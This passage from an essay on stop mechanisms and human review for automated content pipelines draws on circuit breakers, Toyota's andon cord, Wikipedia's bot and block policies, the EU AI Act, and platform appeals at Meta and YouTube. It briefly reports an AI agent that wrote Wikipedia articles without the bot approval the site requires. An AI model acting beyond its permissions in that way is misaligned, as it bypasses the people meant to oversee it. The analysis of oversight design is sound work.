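A software circuit breaker sits between an application and a service that the application calls, such as a remote database. It blocks the calls when too many of them fail. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that everything is flowing and "open" means that nothing is. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* sets out three states:

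1. **Closed.** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts the failures. The count resets at regular intervals, so that occasional failures don't add up. If there are too many within one interval, the breaker opens.
2. **Open.** The breaker rejects every request immediately, without calling the service, while a timer runs.
3. **Half-open.** When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few requests through. After a set number of successes in a row, it closes. A single failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

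A circuit breaker can run its full cycle without anyone knowing. Microsoft recommends a manual override for services whose recovery time varies a lot, and notes that a breaker can alert an administrator when it opens. But the basic design doesn't require a person to read the alert, find the cause or approve the restart. That is acceptable for an overloaded server, which may recover once the traffic drops.

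A model that gets facts wrong won't recover by waiting, and it can pass the half-open trial by luck. If a fault makes 4% of items defective and the breaker requires 20 correct items in a row, the faulty pipeline has a 44% chance of passing. If the timer allows up to three attempts, that chance rises to 83%. A failed database call produces an error message or no answer, but a false summary has the same form as a true one, so someone has to judge the trial items. Meta's "appeals circuit breaker" is better suited to content, because reviewers' decisions on appeals trigger it.

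Microsoft also warns against putting several independent services behind one breaker. If one part of a divided database fails, a shared breaker may block the healthy parts or keep sending requests to the broken one. Similarly, if a publisher used one breaker for all its templates, twenty wrong court reports might not trip it, and if they did, the football results would stop too. Microsoft also describes an optional feature that would be useful to any publisher. The breaker can record the requests it rejects and replay them later, so that stories arriving during a stop aren't lost.

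### The andon cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a rope or presses a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a signboard called an *andon*, and a supervisor hurries to that station to help. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", where one complete job ends. This gives the supervisor time to respond and keeps a halt from interrupting other workers halfway through a job. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes this procedure from a Toyota publication.

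When someone pulls the cord on a Toyota line, the team leader first has a period to deal with the problem, and the line stops if that fails. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes a pull as halting production automatically, but the company described this delay when a reader pointed out that other accounts differ. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, gives the same account. People often describe the cord as a switch that stops the factory, but the halt is limited to one segment of the line. Toyota keeps a stock of partly built cars between segments, so the others can carry on (Lean Blog, 2024).

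A publisher could copy this by giving reviewers a button that holds the item and calls the duty editor, who has 15 minutes to clear the problem before the pipeline stops. If the duty editor settled nine out of ten needless calls in time, the ten reviewers would halt the pipeline by mistake once every 60 days instead of every six. But about 20 more items would go out during those 15 minutes, so the button should stop the template immediately when an item falsely accuses someone of a crime.

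If nobody answers the call, the line stops. By contrast, Meta's alert about the Colombian police cartoon left the entry active until someone reviewed it. If Meta had set the alert to suspend the entry after, say, a day without a response, the software would have stopped removing the cartoon even without a review.

Toyota also assigns the work that follows a call to the team leader, who has to respond, contain the problem and then, when no lamps are lit, investigate the causes of earlier calls and prevent a repeat. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) stresses that leaders have time for this because they aren't kept busy making parts every second. A duty editor with a full queue of articles would have the same responsibility but no time to carry it out.

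The design still relies on workers to pull the cord. Mark Graban, who runs Lean Blog, argues that a worker who pulls it faces immediate consequences, since the station lights up and a supervisor walks over, while the consequences of staying silent fall later on someone else. He thinks supervisors' reactions to false alarms decide whether workers keep using the cord. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, compared with about two at Ford. These figures don't measure how many problems each company had, but it's hard to believe that Toyota's workers had a thousand times as many. A publisher whose reviewers never press the button should ask them why before concluding that the pipeline is sound.

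### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia run bots, programs that edit pages automatically. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy allows people other than a bot's owner to stop it. Many bots have a stop button, or some other way to disable a task, on their user page. For example, a bot can check a particular wiki page before it acts, so that an editor can turn the bot off by changing that page. The policy recommends such a control in some circumstances but doesn't require it. Wikipedia can also restrict who may edit the control page, which prevents abuse but leaves fewer people able to stop the bot.

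An editor who sees a bot causing serious damage should try the stop button and then discuss the problem with the bot's operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor asks on the administrators' noticeboard for the bot to be blocked and notifies the operator. The block is an important backup because it prevents the account from editing regardless of what the bot's code does. The stop button's control page works only if the bot checks it, and a malfunctioning bot may not.

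In March 2026, a Wikipedia administrator blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that researched and wrote articles without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. Volunteers had accepted some of its edits before one of them flagged an article as probable AI text. The block came after volunteers asked the agent about approval on its talk page and it replied that it had not applied, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*.

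Wikipedia also limits the damage a bot can do before anyone notices. Without explicit approval, a bot may usually make no more than 20 edits a minute, and all but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. The maximum is much faster than one volunteer could review, since an hour at that rate produces 1,200 edits, which would take more than three hours to check at ten seconds each. Bots with administrator powers can do more harm, so their operators have to shut them down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour.

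After a stop, Wikipedia's policy requires the bot's operator to repair the damage and answer other editors' questions. A separate account for each bot makes the repair easier, because its edits aren't mixed up with the operator's own. But the policy sets no deadline for the repair and doesn't routinely require the operator to find the cause or pass a new test before restarting. The bot is re-examined only if another editor asks, and it may then face new conditions or lose its approval. At Toyota, the team leader is responsible for both the repair and the investigation, while the basic circuit breaker design doesn't include anyone responsible for either.

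### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state (paragraph 4(e)), and to disregard, override or reverse its output (paragraph 4(d)). Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

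Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For a publisher, it could be a pipeline that releases nothing, but it's less clear for a platform that moderates posts after they appear, since halting the pipeline leaves harmful posts up. The article also doesn't specify how much of a system the stop button must halt, or what the overseer has to do after pressing it.

Most content pipelines fall outside the article because it applies only to high-risk systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which covers fields such as hiring, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure, as the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL summarises. The list does not include writing news or moderating posts, but it does include systems intended to influence how people vote and systems that target job advertisements. A pipeline that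 writes personalised campaign messages would therefore probably need a stop button, while one that writes a newspaper's election reports would not. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in mid-2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so borderline cases were hard to judge.

Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed it, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

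## How a stop can close the way to review

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for both a stop button and the ability to reverse a system's output, but using the stop button can leave people unable to reverse the output. A stop that prevents further mistakes may also cut off reviewers' access to earlier ones or destroy the records of how the pipeline made them. Review can also close while the pipeline keeps running, because a company may lose its reviewers, ban people from the place where they would appeal, or stop reading complaints when it receives too many.

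### One switch for output and review

In a constructed example, the publisher with 2,000 items a day has built its pipeline as a single application that drafts articles, publishes them and runs the reviewers' screen. At 3 p.m. on a Friday, a reviewer notices that the pipeline has published twelve court reports since midnight that name witnesses as defendants. The duty editor turns off the application, and no more of these reports appear.

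When the pipeline stops, the review screen goes down too. Reviewers can't open the 150 items on hold, and the readers' complaint form returns an error. The button for withdrawing a published article is on the same screen, so the twelve false reports stay on the website. The duty editor can remove them only by restarting the pipeline, which would publish more false reports.

The records can also be lost, because the switch doesn't reach the clean-up program on another server that deletes each item's source text and model version after 48 hours. By Monday morning, the program has deleted the records for all twelve reports. A reviewer could have checked all twelve in 48 minutes with the sources on screen. If the reviewer has to get the facts from the court at half an hour per case, the same work takes six hours. Even then, nobody can tell which model version wrote the reports or whether last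 week's are wrong too.

A publisher might build its pipeline this way because one switch is easy to test and hard to misuse. It's also the right design for some emergencies, such as when hackers have taken over the application and could use the review screen to approve their own articles. But most faults in a content pipeline are ordinary errors, and people need the review screen to fix them.

### Fewer reviewers and more automation in 2020

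In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook (as Meta was then called) to send most of their content reviewers home, while their software kept running. This created a natural experiment over the following months, because the amount of human review changed at two large platforms at once. The companies made different choices about appeals.

YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them broke no rule, when it could have limited the software to what the remaining reviewers could check. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), removals of suspected violent extremism and content that might harm children more than tripled. In all, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly double the previous quarter's figure, according to The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software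 enforces rules* (2020).

YouTube kept appeals open and added resources to handle them. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube also mostly avoided issuing strikes, which can cost a user their channel, for removals that no person had reviewed.

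The doubled success rate is good evidence that the software made more mistakes than the usual mix of software and people, but it isn't enough to work out how many. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't. More than a quarter of the removed videos were spam, and spammers seldom appeal. But if just 5% of the removals that nobody appealed were wrong, that would be about 550,000 videos, more than three times the number YouTube reinstated.

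Facebook cut back appeals, telling users that they could register disagreement but that "we likely won't review content a second time" (Gizmodo, *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*, 2020). Appeals fell to almost nothing in every category. Rosen (2020) wrote for the company in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that it did review many of these disagreements and restored posts where appropriate.

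EFF, an American digital rights group, found the effect in Facebook's data for Instagram. Between January and March, Instagram removed about a million posts under its rule on child nudity and sexual exploitation and restored 16,200 of them after appeals. In the next quarter, when Instagram counted no appeals at all, it removed about half as many posts and restored ten. At the earlier rate, it would have restored nearly 8,000. The mix of posts may have changed, but it's hard to see how the software could have become almost perfect just when the people supervising it went home.

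Some correction continued without appeals. Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules, though it apparently processed no appeals in that category. If none of those restorations came from an appeal, they don't support EFF's argument, which contrasts them with Instagram's 70 to show the value of appeals. Facebook more likely found a faulty rule and reversed the resulting removals in bulk. An operator can do that for an error it notices, but a user whose post was removed because of a different error had no way to report it.

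The number of posts Facebook and Instagram acted on also changed. The figures for July to September come from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

| Posts acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
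| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |

Rosen attributed the falls in the last two rows to the shortage of reviewers. Reviewers make many of the decisions in those categories and help improve the software that finds copies of known material. So the loss of human review increased removals where the software could work alone and reduced them in two of the areas where missed posts do the most harm.

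The figures support that reading only weakly. Facebook was then extending its hate speech software to more languages, which would have increased removals even without the pandemic. Its actions on suicide and self-injury posts on Facebook had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million in the first quarter, when reviewers were working most of the time, so the numbers can change a lot for other reasons. The Instagram figures recovered by September even though Facebook still had fewer reviewers than usual.

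None of these counts measures how much harmful material people saw. Facebook normally estimates that from samples, but it said it had prioritized removing content over measurement and couldn't calculate the prevalence of graphic violence or adult nudity that quarter. Facebook lost much of its appeals process and part of its audit just when both would have been most informative. YouTube's August account covers events only through the end of June, so it can't be used to compare that period with the one after reviewers returned.

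### Bans that shut people out of the appeal

A person whose post is removed can usually still log in, find the appeal button and point to other posts that explain the context, but a banned person may lose all of these options. If the ban is a mistake, the appeal may be their only remaining contact with the company, so it matters a great deal who reads it.

In March 2026 Meta announced that software would do more of the work of deciding which accounts break its rules and handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a New York Times investigation to describe what happened to some of the people Meta banned.

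Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later an automated process rejected the appeal. Meta told her it would permanently delete her information and that she could not ask for another review. Deleting the accounts would also leave a later reviewer with nothing to examine.

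After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. Automated appeals are especially ill-suited to a case like this, because the account may have broken the rule while its owner did nothing wrong. A reviewer has to work out who controlled the account at the time. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success until the Times intervened.

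More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In June the Oversight Board upheld a different account ban but stressed the need for due process and appeals, as the digital rights group SMEX noted.

Meta denies that its software does worse than people. A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times raised. Both points may be true, and the second is a fair defence of the new tools, but neither explains why the appeals failed. A tool can make fewer mistakes overall and still be bad at catching its own, because an appeal puts the same unusual case through it again. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people and they all appeal. If reviewers who assess the cases afresh catch 80% of the errors,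 200 people stay banned. If software that tends to make the same errors as the first system catches 20%, 800 stay banned. These percentages are invented, and Meta would have to publish the real ones to answer the complaint.

The Hansons live in Portugal, so if no qualified person supervised the decision on their appeal, Meta probably broke the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints.

### Decisions too senior to appeal

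Human review can also become unavailable when the people who make the first decision have too much authority. In January 2022 an Instagram account that promoted British music posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by the London rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a kind of rap in which artists often describe street violence in the first person. London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta asking it to review everything containing the track, warning that it might provoke retaliation between gangs. Meta's specialist teams decided that the lyrics referred to a real shooting in 2017 and contained a veiled threat, and removed the clip.

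Users could not normally appeal a decision by these teams. Meta sent appeals to its ordinary reviewers, who see only the post, and it reasoned that they would wrongly reverse decisions based on information they didn't have. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) decision records that the appeal button appeared in this case through human error. The user appealed, and an ordinary reviewer found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second request from the police, the specialists removed it again.

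Meta's reasoning is sound if the extra information is good. Here the Board concluded that Meta had too little evidence of a credible threat, so the reviewer who knew less had reached the right answer. The case shows the danger of relying on context from the party that wants the post removed, though one case can't establish that ordinary reviewers would do better in general. According to corrected police figures, all 992 requests the force made to platforms about music in the year to May 2022 concerned drill. The 28 requests sent to Meta led to 24 removals.

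Meta's staff removed 52 other posts containing the track, and its image- and video-matching software removed another 112. One of the posts was on Chinx (OS)'s own account. Its removal added a strike that put the account over the limit for a permanent ban, and six months later a routine program deleted the disabled account and everything on it. The Board, which was already examining the case, asked Meta to refer the artist's post as well, but the post no longer existed. The artist, who had the most at stake, couldn't take part in the review or benefit from it.

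The Board recommended that Meta let users appeal these senior decisions to the Board, and that it preserve accounts involved in open cases. Meta marked the first recommendation as "Implementing in Part" in its *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, and in 2023 it opened a direct appeal route to the Board, which keeps less informed reviewers from overruling specialists.

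Few people use this route to the Oversight Board. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that in August 2024 users could have appealed more than 200,000 such decisions, and did so for just over 220, or about one in 900. YouTube users appealed roughly one removal in 35 in spring 2020. The comparison is rough because the decisions differ in kind, but a gap that wide suggests many people didn't know about the route, found it too much trouble or expected to lose. Meta presents the figures as an expansion of access, but they don't include how many appeals the Board took up, which would be a better measure of access.

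### Closing the door on error reports

Operators rely on outsiders to report errors. AI has made such reports very easy to produce, but reading them still takes a person's time. At the example publisher, 900 reader reports a day would use up every check the reviewers can make, even if all 900 described the same mistake.

Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years, and for some books he credits the first finder of an error with $2.56. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at any report submitted after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question. Language models had helped readers produce reports faster than he could read them, and he insists on verifying each one himself. A random sample showed that the vast majority repeated errors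 other readers had already sent in. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) points out, he did not say that most of the reports were false.

Knuth's condition for reopening deals with the cause of the flood. Once the list is public, readers can check it before they write, and most of the repeats should disappear. But he has set no date, and at the end of November no books were listed as open to reports.

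Software projects have faced a harder version of the problem, because an unread report may describe a flaw that criminals can use. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bug bounty that paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed security flaws. But the share of reports that proved genuine fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public. According to LWN, a site that covers free software, people soon stopped admitting to AI use, and those he banned could open new accounts. Curl ended the payments in January 2026 but kept accepting reports.

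By spring the junk reports had stopped, but the volume was still high. In *Daniel's week*, April 18, 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl now suffered under "a massive load of good reports", one every 20 hours on average. So in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) he announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Paying customers could still get help. Ordinary bug reports also stayed open, but those are public, so using one to report a serious flaw would have revealed it to attackers.

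In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the month with intake closed went "fine". The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency reached them. He didn't know whether attackers had gained anything, though he doubted it. The closure itself made this hard to find out, since the people most likely to know of a new flaw had no ordinary way to report it.

At April's rate, about 40 reports would have arrived during the closure, and Stenberg expected many of them to land at once when intake reopened. *Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026 records seven in the first week, one of them a real flaw of low severity. April's rate would have produced the same number in a week with no closure, so the closure had not built up a backlog. Some researchers may have taken their tools to other projects, where Stenberg saw no real slowdown, and some of the missing reports might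 have been worthless. But an operator that closes its intake shouldn't assume that people will submit later what they would have reported during the closure.

In October, curl brought forward a release to fix one significant flaw and 21 lesser ones, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). If someone had found the significant flaw in early July, the project would probably have heard about it a month late.

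The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, has also paused new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes the company HackerOne, which attributes the pause to AI upsetting the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty open but limited how many reports newcomers can submit.

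### When closing review for a time is justified

In 2020, YouTube reasonably argued that when there aren't enough reviewers to check everything, it's better to remove videos first and review them later. A video that draws children into a dangerous dare can lead to an injury within hours, while a wrongly removed video can be restored. York and McSherry (2020), writing for EFF in the first weeks of the pandemic, put their conditions for accepting automated moderation in their title, *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*.

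The argument applies only to review before removal, not to appeals, and YouTube largely kept to that limit. A suspected post can stay down while its owner waits, so a slow appeal adds little risk. Facebook's staff shortage was real and justified delaying appeals, but Facebook instead told users that a second review was unlikely. EFF complained that same year that Facebook had not made clear whether the change was temporary. Having fewer reviewers also didn't improve protection from the worst material, since Instagram took action on fewer suicide and child exploitation posts.

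Severe violations are also easy to allege. Meta banned Rodney under a rule against one of the worst crimes, and the police described the drill track as a risk to life. A platform can justify acting quickly on accusations like these, before it knows whether they are true, as long as it can undo the result. That condition matters because these accusations do the most damage when they are false. Meta had already disabled Chinx (OS)'s account, so deleting it made no one safer and meant the decision could no longer be undone.

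If an error could cause severe harm, that is a reason to keep accepting error reports. Knuth lost little by closing, because a misprint in one of his books can wait for the next printing. Curl put other people's security at risk by closing. The best defence is that if it had stayed open, its exhausted volunteers would eventually have missed serious flaws or quit. Stenberg at least gave two weeks' notice and a reopening date, and kept to it. The rules for organisations that register their own vulnerabilities, as curl does, require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. When officials reminded Stenberg of this, he replied that the body above curl in that system could step in in an emergency.

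## How to stop output and keep review open

The publisher whose only switch took down its review screen on a Friday afternoon could have avoided most of the damage with two controls. One would stop the pipeline from writing and publishing. The other would govern who can open, correct and reverse the pipeline's existing work, and that access would stay on unless someone had a separate reason to turn it off.

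### Separate controls for output and review

Suppose the publisher moves its review screen to a separate program with its own copy of the records. The next time the pipeline names witnesses as defendants, the duty editor stops the court reports. A reviewer immediately withdraws the false reports and checks them against their sources. Readers can still send complaints, and the other reviewers keep working on the items on hold.

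Besides moving the review screen, the publisher has to make sure that corrections can still reach the website. If they go through the same publishing step as the pipeline's drafts, stopping that step blocks them too. The stop should therefore disable the pipeline's account but leave the editors' accounts able to publish. It should also suspend any program that deletes records. The publisher still needs a way to close the review screen if hackers get an editor's password, but it should use a separate switch for that.

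For review to continue, five things have to survive the stop:

- The item as it stood when the pipeline acted, with its source or the conversation around it. Meta's deletion of Chinx (OS)'s account left the Oversight Board with no post to examine.
- The reason for the decision, including the rule and the evidence. People can't answer an accusation if they don't know what it is.
- The versions of the model and the rule. Without them, a reviewer can correct one item but can't find the others with the same fault.
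- A way in for the affected person that doesn't depend on whatever the operator has stopped. A banned user can't reach an appeal form that requires a login.
- Someone with the authority to reverse the decision, and with permissions that still work during the stop.

The records have to last as long as people can complain. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to do so, so a platform that erased its records after 48 hours could not judge most complaints properly. But removed posts may contain private information or illegal images, so a platform that keeps them should limit who can open them.

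An operator can test all this in a short drill in which one person stops one template, another files a complaint from outside the company, and a reviewer tries to reverse a decision.

### Wikipedia's blocks and talk pages

Wikipedia's volunteer administrators block disruptive people from editing. Under the April 2024 version of Wikipedia's blocking policy, blocks exist to prevent damage, not to punish. A user under a site-wide block can still read everything but can normally edit only their own talk page, where editors leave each other messages. The administrator has to give a clear and specific reason for the block and should post it there.

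The user can appeal by placing a standard request on the same page. An uninvolved administrator then examines the block, the user's past conduct and any new information. The blocking administrator can explain the block but should not refuse the request, and by convention administrators don't usually rule on the same block twice. If other editors are discussing the case elsewhere, an administrator can temporarily lift the block to let the user join that discussion, but the user may not edit anything else.

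A blocked Wikipedia user can still edit their own talk page by default, because a separate setting controls that access. An administrator should turn it off only if the user keeps abusing the page, or uses it to make serious threats or accusations or to expose someone's identity. Users can make any number of unblock requests, but someone who makes them disruptively may lose access to the page. That person can still appeal through the Unblock Ticket Request System. Email through Wikipedia also has its own setting, and an administrator who turns it off should make sure that the talk page is open and that the user knows about the ticket system.

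In the drill music case, Meta blocked appeals because ordinary reviewers could not see the specialists' information. Wikipedia also has a way to handle this problem. Most administrators are not allowed to block anyone on evidence that other administrators can't check. When the evidence is private, the case goes to a small group of volunteers trusted to handle it, and other members of that group review the block. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel that settles the hardest disputes, can also hear some of these appeals in private if there is a compelling reason, according to its *Ban appeals*.

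The policy applies the same separation to bots. If only one of a bot's tasks is malfunctioning and can be disabled separately, administrators should disable only that task. If they have to block the whole bot, they should turn off the setting that also blocks other accounts on the same internet address, because one of those accounts may belong to the bot's operator, who has to explain and fix the fault.

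The policy describes what administrators should do but doesn't set a deadline for answering an appeal. A newcomer may also struggle with the request format or dislike arguing their case in public. Wikipedia's volunteers handle far fewer cases than a large social network does. But a platform of any size can copy the basic design, since it needs only one extra permission that lets a banned user log in and see only the reason for the ban and an appeal form.

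### Published, withheld or limited in reach

While an item waits for review, a platform or publisher can publish it, withhold it or limit its reach. A platform limits a post's reach by leaving it visible to the author's followers but not recommending it to anyone else. A publisher can similarly leave an article on its site but keep it off the front page and out of newsletters and phone alerts.

The best choice depends on how likely the item is to be bad, how much harm a bad item does while visible, and how much people lose when a sound one is withheld. The table uses invented points for one day of waiting. It assumes that limiting reach leaves 20% of the harm from a bad item and causes 30% of the loss from withholding a sound one. The lowest expected total of harm and loss in each row is in bold.

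| Item awaiting review | Chance it is bad | Harm if bad and visible | Loss if sound and withheld | Cost if published | Cost if withheld | Cost if limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm warning | 4% | 50 | 500 | **2** | 480 | 144 |
| Court report written after a faulty update | 30% | 300 | 5 | 90 | **3.5** | 19 |
| Rumour that a restaurant made people ill | 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | **5** |
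| Nude image reported by the person in it | 80% | 1,000 | 10 | 800 | **2** | 161 |

The publisher should release the storm warning even though it might be wrong. The expected harm is 4% of 50, or 2 points, if it is published and 96% of 500, or 480 points, if it is withheld. The nude image should come down at once. That would hold even if the chance of a violation were only 5%, because the expected harm would be 50 points from publishing it and less than 10 from withholding it.

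Limiting an item's reach can be the best choice only when it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the value. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the result would always fall between those of publishing and withholding, so it would never be the best of the three. It works for the restaurant rumour because most of the harm comes from strangers passing the story on, while the author's friends can still read it and reply. It is a poor choice for the nude image because the author's followers may be the people the victim least wants to see it. Limited reach is also hard to notice, so an author may assume that the post was dull and never appeal.

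A long wait for review can also decide the outcome. Meta told the Oversight Board that most views happen when content is fresh, so a platform that leaves a post up during a two-week review has in practice allowed it. If the post is about a protest this Saturday, withholding it for those two weeks amounts to rejecting it.

### The cost of leaving posts up: Meta's cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme gives certain posts extra human review after its software or a reviewer has classified them as breaking a rule. To avoid mistaken removals, Meta normally leaves the posts up and fully visible while they wait. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the most detailed public account of the drawbacks of this approach.

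One part of Meta's cross-check programme covers everything posted by the people and organisations on its lists, which had about 660,000 entries in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Those listed included politicians, journalists and human rights defenders, but also valuable advertisers. Their posts could go through as many as five reviews before Meta removed them. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up, so removal required every reviewer to find a violation.

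Meta's target for the first of the extra reviews was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. Final decisions took more than five days on average, with averages of about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One item spent 222 days in the queue. The Board cites press reports that the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog. By the reasoning in the table, it should have hidden the video first and reviewed it afterwards.

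The other part of cross-check covers posts by any user. Software selects those where acting against the post seems likely to be a mistake with serious consequences. Meta didn't guarantee these posts a review. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision, usually a removal. Harmful posts could therefore stay up while most people were seeing them, and Meta could still remove harmless ones without review. Reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they reached. The rate for the rest may have been lower, because the software put the most doubtful removals first, but Meta was probably removing many posts it would have cleared if someone had looked.

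For listed accounts, reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of posts, depending on the period. Leaving posts up until review is usually right when reviewers clear 90% of them, but at 30%, seven in ten of the posts left up break the rules. The Board recommended that Meta use these rates to decide how to treat posts awaiting review, for example by acting sooner on types of violation that reviewers seldom clear. Meta agreed to study the rates but refused to base decisions on them, because that could create an assumption of guilt before the review. That worry is reasonable if the rates are for a language or region, since people would be treated differently because of where they live. But leaving every post up also relies on an assumption, one that favours the people on the list over anyone their posts harm.

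Meta accepted the Board's recommendation to stop delaying all action on posts that may be severe violations. It said it already removed some extremely serious material during review and reduced the visibility of other material. It refused to publish how many views posts get before cross-check finds that they break the rules, the figure that would best show the harm caused by the delays.

The delays have since shrunk. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* relays Meta's statement that it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts and cut resolution time by 96% for 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, compared with the previous six months. That would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. But the figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which could easily include a post that waits 222 days. The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in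 half* reported that Meta had also cut the lists by 55%, which would have reduced the work.

In late 2024 Meta changed direction and began extending cross-check and similar programmes to more users. It reported that it had moved its regional teams to the final stage of review. As a result, those teams no longer had time to look regularly for people who should be on the lists, such as a local journalist unknown to Meta's head office. In Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2025) writes that the company consulted the Board about the expansion and invested more in a system that sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. The report doesn't include new figures for how long posts wait.

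The Oversight Board describes another Meta system, High Impact False Positive Override, in which Meta checks for mistakes after acting on a post rather than before, as in cross-check. A platform could use override for the kinds of post that do serious harm within hours and cross-check for the rest. The choice would then depend on the post rather than on who wrote it.

### Reasons, complaints and outside disputes in EU law

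Three articles of the Digital Services Act require much of what has to remain in place when output stops. Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to give a user a clear and specific explanation when it removes or demotes their post, suspends their payments or closes their account because of a violation. The explanation must include the facts, the rule, whether software found the post or made the decision, and how to contest it. A platform that quietly limits a post's reach during a review therefore owes its author an explanation too. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

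Article 20 gives people a way to complain about a platform's decision and requires qualified staff, who can reverse it, to supervise complaints. Complaints are free, and people can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported. A platform can use software to sort complaints or suggest an answer, as long as software doesn't decide alone. Wikipedia's policy requires the reviewer to be someone new, but Article 20 doesn't. Rights groups had asked Facebook for a new reviewer, according to Techdirt's *Rights Groups Demand Facebook Set Up Real Due Process Around Content Moderation*.

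Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but the ruling doesn't bind it, so a ban can stay in place even if the body finds it was wrong. None of the three articles requires the platform to restore a post while a complaint is pending. The smallest companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

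One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, of which more than 12,000 qualified for review. Courthouse News reported that the centre had nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025. The EU total is higher because these figures cover only one body.

When users complained that a platform had left up hate speech they had reported, the Centre disagreed with the platform 70% of the time. The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* gives rates of 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. It also reports the Centre's complaint that platforms were obstructing independent review of suspended accounts. An outside reviewer can't judge a ban without seeing the account, so review can fail here even though the law provides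 for it.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

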